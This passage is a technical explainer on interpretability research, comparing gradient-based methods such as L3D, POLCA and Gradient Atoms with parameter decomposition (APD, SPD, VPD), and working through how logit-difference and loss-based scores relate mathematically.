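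Matena and Raffel then moved the parameters along individual components. In a typical case on the sentiment data, the model's output changed 16.5 times as much on a component's top examples as on random ones, compared with 3.8 times for the gradient clusters. On trivia, the ratios were 45 and 33. The top examples weren't unusually sensitive to parameter changes in general, so the components have a selective effect. Matena and Raffel conclude that the components are causally important for those examples, but caution that this doesn't prove that the model runs a particular algorithm.

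NPEFF finds factors that nobody specified, but each of these decompositions covers one task's dataset. The result depends more on the choice of task than a decomposition of general text would, because the researcher has already chosen the inputs and possible answers.

### Gradients towards another example's output

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), the method of Chrisman and colleagues, also does without correct answers. For each example x_i it draws another example at random, uses the model's output on that one as the reference output y_r, and computes

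∇_W D(f(x_i, W), y_r), evaluated at the trained parameters W₀

Here f(x_i, W) is the model's output on the example, and D measures divergence, using normalised squared error for networks that output numbers and KL divergence for those that output probabilities. The reference must differ from the model's own output, or the gradient would be zero.

L3D learns a set of directions that can rebuild these gradients a few at a time:

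∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

The matrix V_in turns a gradient into one score per component. Λ keeps the scores with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero, and V_out turns the remaining scores back into a change in the parameters. The columns of V_out are the components. In every experiment, Chrisman and colleagues kept the top 10% of scores across a batch of examples. The reconstruction error is the length of the part of the gradient that the components don't reconstruct, divided by the length of the original gradient. Chrisman and colleagues also require each component to have low rank, which limits how complicated a change it can make to any one weight matrix. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D reconstructs gradients, while related methods reconstruct the weights. L3D's components therefore don't have to add up to the model's weights.

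The main tests used small networks built to perform several known computations at once, with only a few inputs active at a time.

| What the network computes | Components | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of 5 inputs, squeezed through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% |
| Weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10 | 6.4% |
| The squares of 5 inputs | 5 | 32% |

In all three networks, each component corresponded to one input. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between inputs that share the two hidden units. Much of the 32% probably comes from their settings, which keep the top 10% of scores. With only five components, that allows an average of half a component per example. In another network, where inputs were active in groups of five, L3D found a component for each group and left its spare components unused.

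The weighted sums provide the strongest evidence that a component can match a computation. Multiplying the weights along each component gave estimates of the coefficients the network had learned to apply to each input, and the estimates agreed closely with the true coefficients (r² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Grouping similar examples couldn't have produced these estimates. But a gradient method should work well on this network because it is close to linear, so the effects of small parameter changes are good predictors of the effects of large ones.

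The squaring network was a harder test because it has four hidden layers and a more complicated loss. Pushing its parameters along one component mainly changed the output for one input. Larger pushes also affected the other outputs, though much less. In the copying network, Chrisman and colleagues could switch off one computation by pushing the parameters far enough. They report that this is less straightforward in networks with more complicated losses, so a researcher who has found a component can't necessarily ablate it.

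Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With 100 components, the reconstruction error was 40%. One component had its largest effect after the word "Thank", where the model predicts "you", and another after phrases like "shook his", where it predicts "head". They judged most of the 100 interpretable from examples like these, but they describe the results as primarily qualitative and did little tuning. The reconstruction error was lower for a block of an image classifier, at 23%, but its components were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never active.

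### Following the loss through training

All of these methods take their gradients from a finished model. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead look at how the loss on each example fell while the model was learning. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides the change in an example's loss between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different moments in training. The share credited to a direction b is approximately

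(b · gradient of the example's loss) × (b · change in the parameters)

plus a correction for curvature. If the gradient along b is −0.5 and training moves the parameters by 0.2 along b, this movement receives credit for a change of −0.1 in the loss. A direction gets no credit if the parameters never moved along it, however steep the loss is there. POLCA therefore measures what the model did learn, while a gradient from a finished model describes what it could still change.

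The directions come from the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Kangaslahti and colleagues take the directions of strongest curvature at successive checkpoints and discard those along which the average loss didn't fall overall. For each remaining direction, they keep a running total of each example's credited changes and group the examples whose totals follow similarly shaped curves over time. They do this separately for each direction, so one example can belong to several groups.

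They tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digits' positions but not carrying, and only 51% of the digits in the best cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% did. An earlier method that assigns credit to individual parameters, instead of directions that combine many of them, reached 79%. These figures are for the best cluster only, and POLCA has more chances to produce a good one because it makes a new set of clusters for every direction, while the loss curves are grouped only once. Even so, a cluster made up almost entirely of carries is hard to dismiss, since the researchers did not specify carrying in advance.

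In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One such cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, a cluster of noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved the opposite way during training from a cluster of similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Ordinary loss curves for the same clusters were smooth and showed no sign of these changes.

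POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive Hessian calculations, so Kangaslahti and colleagues used it only on small models. They also caution that a direction of strong curvature could mix several concepts.

### Steering a model with shared gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied the approach to a much larger model, Gemma-3 4B, and used the resulting directions to change its behaviour. The model had been fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The added matrices had 2.2 million parameters, all in the attention layers. The gradients cover only these parameters, so the method can identify changes to the added matrices but can't divide up the 4 billion original weights.

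The starting point is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each whole document, meaning one instruction with its response. Raw gradients would let a few directions with strong curvature dominate. Rosser therefore estimates the average Fisher matrix over the training set, keeps 50 of its main directions in each of 136 small matrices, and rescales the gradient along each one:

rescaled entry = entry / √(curvature + a small constant)

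This reduces 2.2 million numbers per document to 6,800. After scaling each result to a length of 1, Rosser uses sparse dictionary learning to express it as a combination of a few "atoms" from a shared set of 500:

ĝ_i ≈ Σ α_ij d_j, with most of the α_ij equal to zero

Here ĝ_i is the rescaled gradient for document i, d_j is an atom, and α_ij is how much of that atom the document uses. A penalty controls how many atoms each document uses. At the chosen penalty, a typical atom was active on about 100 documents. With a penalty ten times smaller, it was active on about 2,500, half the dataset. With a penalty ten times larger, no atom was active.

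To judge an atom, Rosser took its top 20 documents and averaged the cosine similarities between their original gradients. This coherence score exceeded 0.5 for 5 of the 500 atoms and 0.1 for 43. A score of 0.1 is higher than it looks, because two random directions in 2.2 million dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.01 of zero, although the gradients of two random documents are probably more similar than that. Rosser regards most of the remaining atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

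The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no answers, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. The atoms grouped documents by the kind of response required rather than by subject. This fits the idea that gradients reflect processing more than content. But the dataset consisted of instructions of just these kinds, so more natural text might yield different atoms.

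Rosser converted five atoms back into changes to the 2.2 million parameters and added or subtracted them at five strengths. For each atom, Rosser tested for the behaviour with 100 questions, about 60 of which invited it, and detected it with a simple text-matching rule, such as checking for at least two lines that began with a bullet.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered rate | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
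|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is by far the clearest result. The smaller increases are less convincing because, with 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and each figure in the last two columns is the most extreme of ten settings. The decreases are also ambiguous, because a push that damages the model can suppress a behaviour without affecting whatever normally produces it. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent, which by itself would lower the rate of yes-or-no answers.

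Coherence did not predict how well an atom would steer the model. The bullet atom had a coherence just above 0.1 and raised its behaviour by 61 points, while the yes-or-no atom had a coherence of 0.647 and raised its behaviour by only 12 points. Rosser suggests that steering also depends on how close the model already is to its maximum rate for a behaviour. Results from five selected atoms can't rule out a relationship, but they show that very similar gradients don't guarantee a strong effect.

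Even the bullet result shows only that a particular change to the added parameters is enough to make the model write lists. The unsteered model might write its lists through the same parameters, or mainly through original weights that the gradients didn't cover. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the relevant parts while the unsteered model was writing a list.

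## How does reproducing the model's output on all data pick out components?

Parameter decomposition uses ablation to find components. It splits a model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and adjusts the split until, on any given input, all but a few parts can be removed without changing the model's output.

Suppose a matrix turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, 5x₂). It is the sum of one part that outputs (3x₁, 0) and another that outputs (0, 5x₂). On the input (2, 0), the second part outputs only zeros, so removing it has no effect. But the matrix is also the sum of a part that outputs (3x₁, x₁) and one that outputs (0, 5x₂ − x₁). On (2, 0), these give (6, 2) and (0, −2), so the model needs both to output (6, 0). Parameter decomposition would favor the first split because it needs fewer parts on such inputs. If every input had two non-zero numbers, both splits would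 always need both parts, and this criterion wouldn't favor either one.

### From whole-network parts to rank-one pieces

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains how it works and why it was hard to use. APD runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the weights contributed to the output. It then runs the network again using only the sum of the k parts with the highest estimates. Training pushes the second output towards the first, while keeping the sum of all the parts close to the original weights and each part simple.

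Each part in APD is as large as the whole network, so ten thousand parts for a model with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, and APD found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings. Its gradient estimates can also miss a part that the model can't do without, like the attention head fixed on "Mary".

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, changed all three things. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

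W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Piece c measures how far the incoming activation points along the vector V_c and outputs that multiple of the vector U_c. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, one piece takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. There can be more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for networks that pack many computations into the same weights. SPD also replaced k with a learned estimate of each piece's importance, and the gradient estimates with actual ablations of random strength. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all their toy networks, including two that they found too difficult to manage with APD.

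The 2026 successor is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a whole language model.

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Vectors as large as the network | Rank-one pieces of single matrices | Rank-one pieces of single matrices |
| How it picks the necessary parts | The k highest gradient estimates | Learned importance, based on each piece's own response | Learned importance, based on activations throughout the network |
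| What it does with the others | Removes them all together | Shrinks them by random amounts | Shrinks them by random amounts and by the most harmful amounts it can find |
| Main tests | Toy networks | Toy networks | A 67-million-parameter language model |

### Importance and masks

In VPD, a separate network predicts a causal importance g for every piece at every token position. An importance of 1 means that the output at that position depends on the piece, and 0 means that a researcher could remove the piece wholly or partly without changing the output. The network is an eight-layer transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, including activations from later positions in the text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study.

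VPD tests the predicted importances by multiplying each piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

The mask can take any value from g to 1, so a piece with g = 1 always stays intact and a piece with g = 0 can be removed completely. With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The masked pieces add up to new weight matrices, W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, which replace the model's original weights. Training then lowers the KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's output.

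The pieces don't add up exactly to the original weights, so VPD puts the difference into one leftover matrix for each weight matrix. It sets the leftovers' importance to 0, which means the output shouldn't depend on them, and penalises their size.

Giving every piece an importance of 1 would match the model's output perfectly but explain nothing. VPD therefore adds a penalty of gᵖ for each piece at each position, where g is the piece's importance, and lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. For an importance of 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 when p is 2 but 0.40 when p is 0.4. By the end of training, an intermediate importance is penalized nearly as much as an importance of 1.

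This penalty doesn't discourage using one piece for two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a frequency penalty, which multiplies a piece's total use s by log₂(1 + s). Suppose a piece has an importance of 1 on 500 positions in a batch, half of them for each computation. Its frequency penalty is 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480. Two separate pieces with 250 positions each would have a lower total penalty, about 3,990, so the frequency penalty favors splitting them. Even with it, some pieces in their decompositions still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

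### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose piece A adds 5 to the logit for "Mary" and piece B, in a different matrix, subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only A lowers it by 5 and removing only B raises it by 5. A method that tests only whether both can be removed at once would leave both out of its explanation.

VPD has to allow for every combination of masks. If both pieces have an importance of 0, their combined effect is 5m_A − 5m_B, which can be anything from −5 to 5 and, with random masks, is about 1.7 in size on average. If only A has an importance of 1, the effect can still be as large as 5 when B's mask is 0. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only when both masks are always 1, so both pieces must have an importance of 1.

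The strict rule counts two pieces even when they achieve nothing together. Bushnaq and colleagues defend it with an example of what a looser rule would allow. Without looking inside the model, someone could make up a set of weights for each training text that gives the model's output on that text. Each set would have an importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all others, and one last part would make the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition is just a lookup table, but it would pass perfectly with a single part per text if the only test were to remove all the unimportant parts together. It fails under VPD's masks, which leave the weights for other texts partly switched on and so spoil the output.

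The same rule lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and a second set explains it on another, a model with both sets should give the right output on both. Under the looser rule, the second set could interfere with the first.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked for lookup-table behaviour by varying the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main run. In every run, about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. In a similar comparison with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers with only a few units active at once, the number of units in use rose roughly in proportion to the number available. A lookup table would also have used more pieces as more became available, so VPD's steady count is evidence against one, though it doesn't prove that the pieces are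 the right ones.

### Why random masks are not enough

SPD samples r at random, which can miss failures that depend on many pieces at once. For example, 10,000 pieces might have an importance of 0, with half adding 0.01 to a logit and half subtracting 0.01. Random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. But keeping every piece that adds and removing every piece that subtracts shifts it by 50.

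When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, an optimiser could find permitted masks that reproduced the model's output worse than random. VPD therefore also trains on adversarial masks. An optimiser changes r by gradient ascent to make the KL divergence as large as possible, three updates at a time, and training then adjusts the pieces and importances to bring the divergence back down. The full training objective is

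β₁ · KL with adversarial masks + β₂ · KL with random masks + β₃ · use + β₄ · frequency + β₅ · size of the leftovers

where each β sets the weight of one term.

The example with 10,000 pieces also shows that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Those pieces normally produce harmless noise and matter only under a very unusual choice of masks. A decomposition that had to be robust to every choice of masks would have to count all 10,000 as important.

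For evaluation, the optimiser must therefore use one value of r per piece across a batch of 128 texts. Masks tuned to the noise on a single text would do little damage to the model's output on the other 127, so large damage is more likely to come from a consistent flaw in the decomposition.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The decomposition covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. Training began with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ended up with an average importance above one in a million. The model needs about 205 of those 9,972 pieces, or 2.1%, at a typical position.

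Bushnaq and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out text with different pieces switched on and the leftovers removed. They also reported "pretraining compute recovered", which is how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
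| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8% |

Running the model with only the pieces whose importance is above 0 raises the loss by 0.23. The geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The original model was at this loss about 12,000 steps into its 100,000-step training run.

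The 12% figure makes the result look worse than the loss does, because the loss falls more slowly as training goes on. The last 88% of the run lowered the loss by only 0.23, so the decomposition isn't missing 88% of what the model does. But it could still be missing many rare skills, since losing them might raise the average loss only slightly. The 12% figure is also generous in one respect, because the learning rate was still high early in the run. A run planned to end after 12,000 steps would probably have reached a lower loss by then.

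The loss was 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 with only the important pieces kept, so the pieces labelled unimportant evidently help a little. If the pieces with an importance of 0 had no effect, switching them on at random strengths would not change the loss. Some of the gap may come from the training, which used random masks but never kept only the important pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues left that setting out of training on purpose, because a decomposition can match the output almost perfectly under it without capturing the model's computation.

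The adversarial test gives more reason for doubt. The masks produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives 67.2. At 40.2, the masked model must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model, even though the optimiser could change only pieces that the importance network had rated as less than fully important.

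Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to masks optimised for about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more, though they suspect that substantially more robustness is achievable. They don't know how much robustness an explanation needs, but they suggest requiring enough for the ablations people want to perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology without affecting other subjects. Nobody would find the masks from 320 steps by accident, but those masks had to work on 128 texts at once, so the failure is hard to attribute entirely to noise in particular texts.

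The comparison with transcoders shows why closely matching the model's output isn't enough by itself. Transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's activations, and VPD had a lower loss than those transcoders for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained to match the model's final output. One type was trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. It raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by roughly 3 when each layer received the output of the replaced layers before it. Transcoders trained on the output of replaced layers failed when tested with the original activations, evidently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers don't do. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test, so it was less accurate than the best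 transcoders but depended much less on the test conditions.

### Editing the model's emoticons

If a piece has a specific role, changing it should change the corresponding behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed one of them so that the model would continue with "o", making a surprised face.

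The edit leaves the piece's read direction V alone and replaces its write direction U:

W′ = W − (U + α · u_o) Vᵀ

Here u_o is a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises the logit for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because this piece's reading is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited piece adds −3 × −2 = 6 units in the direction of "o".

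They measured side effects as the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions, first on the 20 tokens on either side of an affected emoticon and then on unaffected tokens throughout the dataset. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" at the affected positions while changing other predictions as little as possible.

| Compared with the manual edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
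|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

The manual edit therefore did worse than fine-tuning when there was plenty of data, and did better only on text unlike the 10 examples. The researchers call the task cherry-picked, because they chose it after noticing that a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit was also the first interpretable technique they tried, so others may do better.

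Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company behind much of the work, treats the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real computational machinery. The experiment supports this for V, which must pick out emoticons fairly selectively for the edit to change them without disturbing much other text. But the edit discarded the original U, so it doesn't show what the piece used to contribute to the output. The researchers also measured the probability of "o" only where the piece was active, which leaves out any emoticons it misses.

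### Mechanisms that span several pieces

Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may need several matrices. In the toy networks for SPD, the researchers knew which pieces belonged together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped pieces that tend to be important at the same token position. This method can't link pieces that work together across positions, such as one that marks a name early in a sentence and another that locates it from a later position. They seldom used the groups because they could interpret most pieces individually.

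Another way to group pieces is by gradients. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and varied only the grouping rule. Shared importance recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks better than the Fisher geometry of the output gradients, which is also the basis of NPEFF. Mayner had predicted the opposite. Mayner also favoured shared importance for the 67-million-parameter model, but that grouping can't be checked in the same way because nobody knows the model's true mechanisms.

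VPD can find computations that a model performs on almost every token, and two of the attention pieces it found are important on more than 96% of positions. But the penalties on use give it less basis for dividing such computations into parts. If the model uses the whole computation every time, no split reduces the number of parts used, as in the example where both inputs are always non-zero. Someone who considers the computation a single mechanism will be content to leave it whole, but finding separate steps within it would require another criterion.

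### Cost and larger models

The decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself trained on, but each step also had to run and train the much larger importance network. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need a larger importance network and that deeper models may need more adversarial steps. The October 2026 version of the paper still describes the same 67-million-parameter model, and no decomposition of a larger language model appears to have been published so far.

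Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running VPD on a narrower set of texts for targeted investigations and edits. This would save computation and recover only the pieces that matter in those texts. The researcher would then choose the inputs, as in a metric-defined circuit, but the score would still cover the model's whole output.

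## How are the metric and the loss related mathematically?

For a language model, every score described so far is a function of the logits. A parameter can change a score only by changing the logits, so by the chain rule the gradient of any score S has two factors:

∇S = Jᵀ v

The Jacobian matrix J has a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the change in one token's logit per small change in one parameter. The vector v gives, for each token, the change in the score per small change in that token's logit. J depends on the model and the input but not on the score, so two scores have different gradients on the same input only if their vectors v differ.

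The derivative of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is +1 with respect to the "Mary" logit, −1 with respect to the "John" logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. If increasing a parameter raises the "Mary" logit at a rate of 3 and the "John" logit at a rate of 1, the derivative of the logit difference with respect to that parameter is 3 − 1 = 2.

Cross-entropy loss is ln(Σ e^z) minus the logit of the token that came next, where the sum runs over all the logits z. Differentiating the first term with respect to the logits gives the predicted probabilities p, and differentiating the second subtracts 1 at the token that came next. The gradient is therefore v = p − y, where y is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses fine-tuning using the negative of this gradient, y − p, which is the vector from the model's prediction to the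 right answer.

In a toy vocabulary of "Mary", "John" and "other", logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The correct token is "Mary".

| Score | Formula for v | Mary | John | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +1 and −1 on the two names | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of the right token | p(Mary) × (y − p) | 0.132 | −0.096 | −0.035 |
| Cross-entropy loss | p − y | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

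Lowering the loss means raising "Mary" and lowering both of the others. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* studies these two pushes separately during training. In smaller language models, they became completely opposed at about the time the models saturated, so any progress on one undid progress on the other.

The logit difference is the difference between two losses. In the toy example, the loss is 0.17 for "Mary" and would be 2.17 if the next token were "John", so the logit difference is 2.17 − 0.17 = 2. Both losses contain the same term, ln(Σ e^z), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The logits of other tokens enter the loss only through that term, so the logit difference does not depend on them.

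The vector v also affects any method that compares gradients between examples, because the dot product of two examples' gradients is vᵀ J J′ᵀ v′, where the primes mark the second example. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which tries to stop models from refusing harmless requests, also uses J J′ᵀ to estimate how training on one prompt changes the output on another. Suppose a model has the same Jacobian on two examples and gives each name a probability of 50% on both. If the right answer is "Mary" on one and "John" on the other, the two vectors are exactly opposite, so the loss gradients have a cosine of −1 even though the model may have done the same computation both times. This may partly explain why most of the clusters that Michaud and colleagues found contained predictions of a single token.

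### When only two tokens matter

If "Mary" and "John" have nearly all the probability between them, the loss depends only on the logit difference, LD:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−LD))

∇loss = −(1 − p) ∇LD, where 1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^LD)

Here p is the probability of "Mary". The minus sign appears because a better prediction has a higher logit difference but a lower loss. Apart from the sign, the two gradients point the same way and differ only in length. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 when the names are equally likely, 0.12 when LD is 2, and 0.007 when LD is 5.

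On a single prompt, this factor multiplies every parameter's gradient equally, so both scores rank the parameters in the same order. Averaging over prompts can change the order. Suppose one parameter raises LD at a rate of 1 on prompts where LD is 0, and another does so at the same rate on the same number of prompts where LD is 5. Their average effects on LD are equal, but the first parameter's average effect on the loss is about 75 times the second's.

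Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, saw this shrinkage in a network that classified images as cars or trucks. They trained the network on the same images with cross-entropy and with squared error, and measured the gradient from a group of unusual but correctly labelled images along the direction in which the loss curved most. With cross-entropy, the group's gradient still pointed along that direction, but its squared component there was smaller by orders of magnitude. Images with wrong labels kept their large gradients because the network never gave those labels high probability.

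The loss gradient is therefore a poor way to find the parts of the model that produce confident predictions. If LD is 5 and one part of the model contributes 8 to it, removing that part lowers LD to −3 and raises the loss by 3.04. Multiplying 8 by the gradient factor gives a predicted rise of only 0.05.

With a larger vocabulary, a similar identity holds for the log-odds of the right token, f = ln(p / (1 − p)). *TRAK* (2023), a method for tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples, uses this quantity. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)) for any number of tokens, and the gradient factor is again 1 − p. But f compares "Mary" with all the other tokens together, while the logit difference compares it with "John" alone.

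The loss and the logit difference can be very different comparisons on the name sentences. In GPT-2 small, the right name has an average probability of 49% and an average logit difference of 3.56. In a prompt with both values, where "Mary" is the right name, "John" would have a probability of 1.4% and the remaining tokens would together have almost 50%. The loss vector's entry for "John" would be 0.014, and its entries for the remaining tokens would add up to about 0.50. Most of the loss gradient would therefore concern the choice between "Mary" and tokens other than the two names, which the logit difference leaves out. This makes the two-token identity a bad approximation for the task that researchers have studied most.

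*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared the loss, the log-odds and the right token's logit as scores for tracing predictions to training data, and found fairly little difference, with the loss slightly ahead. This is weak evidence about circuits, because none of the three scores compares the right token with one chosen alternative. The method also multiplies each gradient by a factor that converts effects on the score into effects on the loss. For the log-odds, this gives exactly the loss gradient, so any difference between the log-odds and the loss had to come from other steps.

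### Two parts whose effects don't add up

Suppose two parts of a model produce the logits in the toy example. Part A adds 2 to the logits of both names. Part B adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 1 from that of "John".

| Parts present | Logits (Mary, John, other) | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.17 |
| B only | 1, −1, 0 | 2 | 0.41 |
| A only | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
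| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

Removing A leaves the logit difference unchanged and raises the loss by 0.24. Removing B lowers the logit difference by 2 and raises the loss by 0.59. A circuit based on the logit difference would therefore contain only B.

Removing both parts raises the loss by 0.93, which is 0.10 more than the sum of the separate effects. Once "Mary" has most of the probability, further improvement lowers the loss only slightly, so removing either part has a larger effect when the other is missing. Removing A raises the loss by 0.24 if B is present and by 0.34 if it isn't. But the parts' contributions to the logit difference here, 0 and 2, add up to 2 whichever part is removed first.

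A "share of the loss" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a rule for dividing the credit. Crediting each part with the effect of removing it from the full model leaves 0.10 unassigned. Crediting each with the effect of adding it to the empty model gives 0.34 and 0.69, which is 0.10 too much. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts there are two orders:

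A: (0.24 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.29

B: (0.59 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.64

These add up to 0.93, but other rules also divide the total exactly. Integrated gradients, for example, turns both parts up gradually from zero to full strength and adds up the gradient along the way, which gives A 0.31 and B 0.62. The rules disagree only slightly in this example, but nothing in the network determines which is right. The computation for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of parts, because it needs the loss for every subset. The 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million subsets. For thousands of parts, a researcher would have to sample orders instead.

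Using gradients from the full model requires no rule, because the linear estimates for removing each part always sum to the estimate for removing both. *TRAK* likewise notes that, in methods that assign credit to training examples, a first-order approximation is equivalent to assuming that contributions add. But the estimates can sum to the wrong total. In the example, the gradient predicts that removing A will raise the loss by 0.08 and removing B by 0.27, for a total of 0.35, while the actual total is 0.93.

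The missing amount comes from curvature, meaning that the slope changes as a part is removed. Curvature also causes errors in attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a curvature term and a remainder. The curvature term is usually larger and takes one extra gradient-like calculation. For part A, adding it improves the estimate from 0.08 to 0.16, still short of 0.24. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components can account for most of the error. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of it, so actually patching just those four would remove most of the error.

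Choosing the logit difference as the score removes only the non-linearity from converting logits into a loss. The layers between a patched component and the logits are also non-linear, so a linear estimate can be inaccurate for any score.

### How often the example occurs

Part B lowers the loss by about 0.6 nats on each sentence where it matters (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If such sentences again supply one token in 100,000 and B does nothing elsewhere, it lowers the average loss over the corpus by 0.6 / 100,000, or about 6 millionths of a nat per token. A part that lowered the loss by only 0.01 nats, but on one token in ten, would lower the average by 0.001 nats, about 170 times as much. The logit difference is averaged only over a set of name sentences, so B scores 2 however rare those sentences are in ordinary text.

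Michaud and colleagues also model the average loss as a sum over skills, each weighted by how often it is used. They assume that these frequencies follow a power law. The exponent they infer from the scaling of Pythia models is 1.083, so a model would use its thousandth most common skill about 1,800 times less often than its most common one. If the two skills helped equally when used, their contributions to the average loss would differ by the same factor.

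A researcher can change these weights by averaging differently. Averaging only over tokens where B matters gives 0.6 again, but the researcher must then decide which tokens those are. The researcher can also average the loss within each text before averaging across texts. A token in a 20-token text then counts 50 times as much as one in a 1,000-token text, so B's credit depends on the length of the texts that contain name sentences.

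Michaud and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1, which removes the factor 1 − p. When only two tokens matter, the scaled gradients of the loss and the logit difference then differ only in sign. With more tokens, they can differ by more than sign, because scaling doesn't change a gradient's direction. Matena and Raffel scale their matrices to a common size for a related reason. Otherwise, the examples with the largest matrices, which are usually atypical, would dominate the result.

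Scaling does not correct for rarity. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain on average 0.1 tokens from the name sentences, so clustering would almost certainly not produce a group for them. After scaling, the size of a cluster also no longer indicates its share of the loss, because a token with almost no loss counts as much as one with a large loss. A researcher would have to measure the effect on the loss separately to recover that share.

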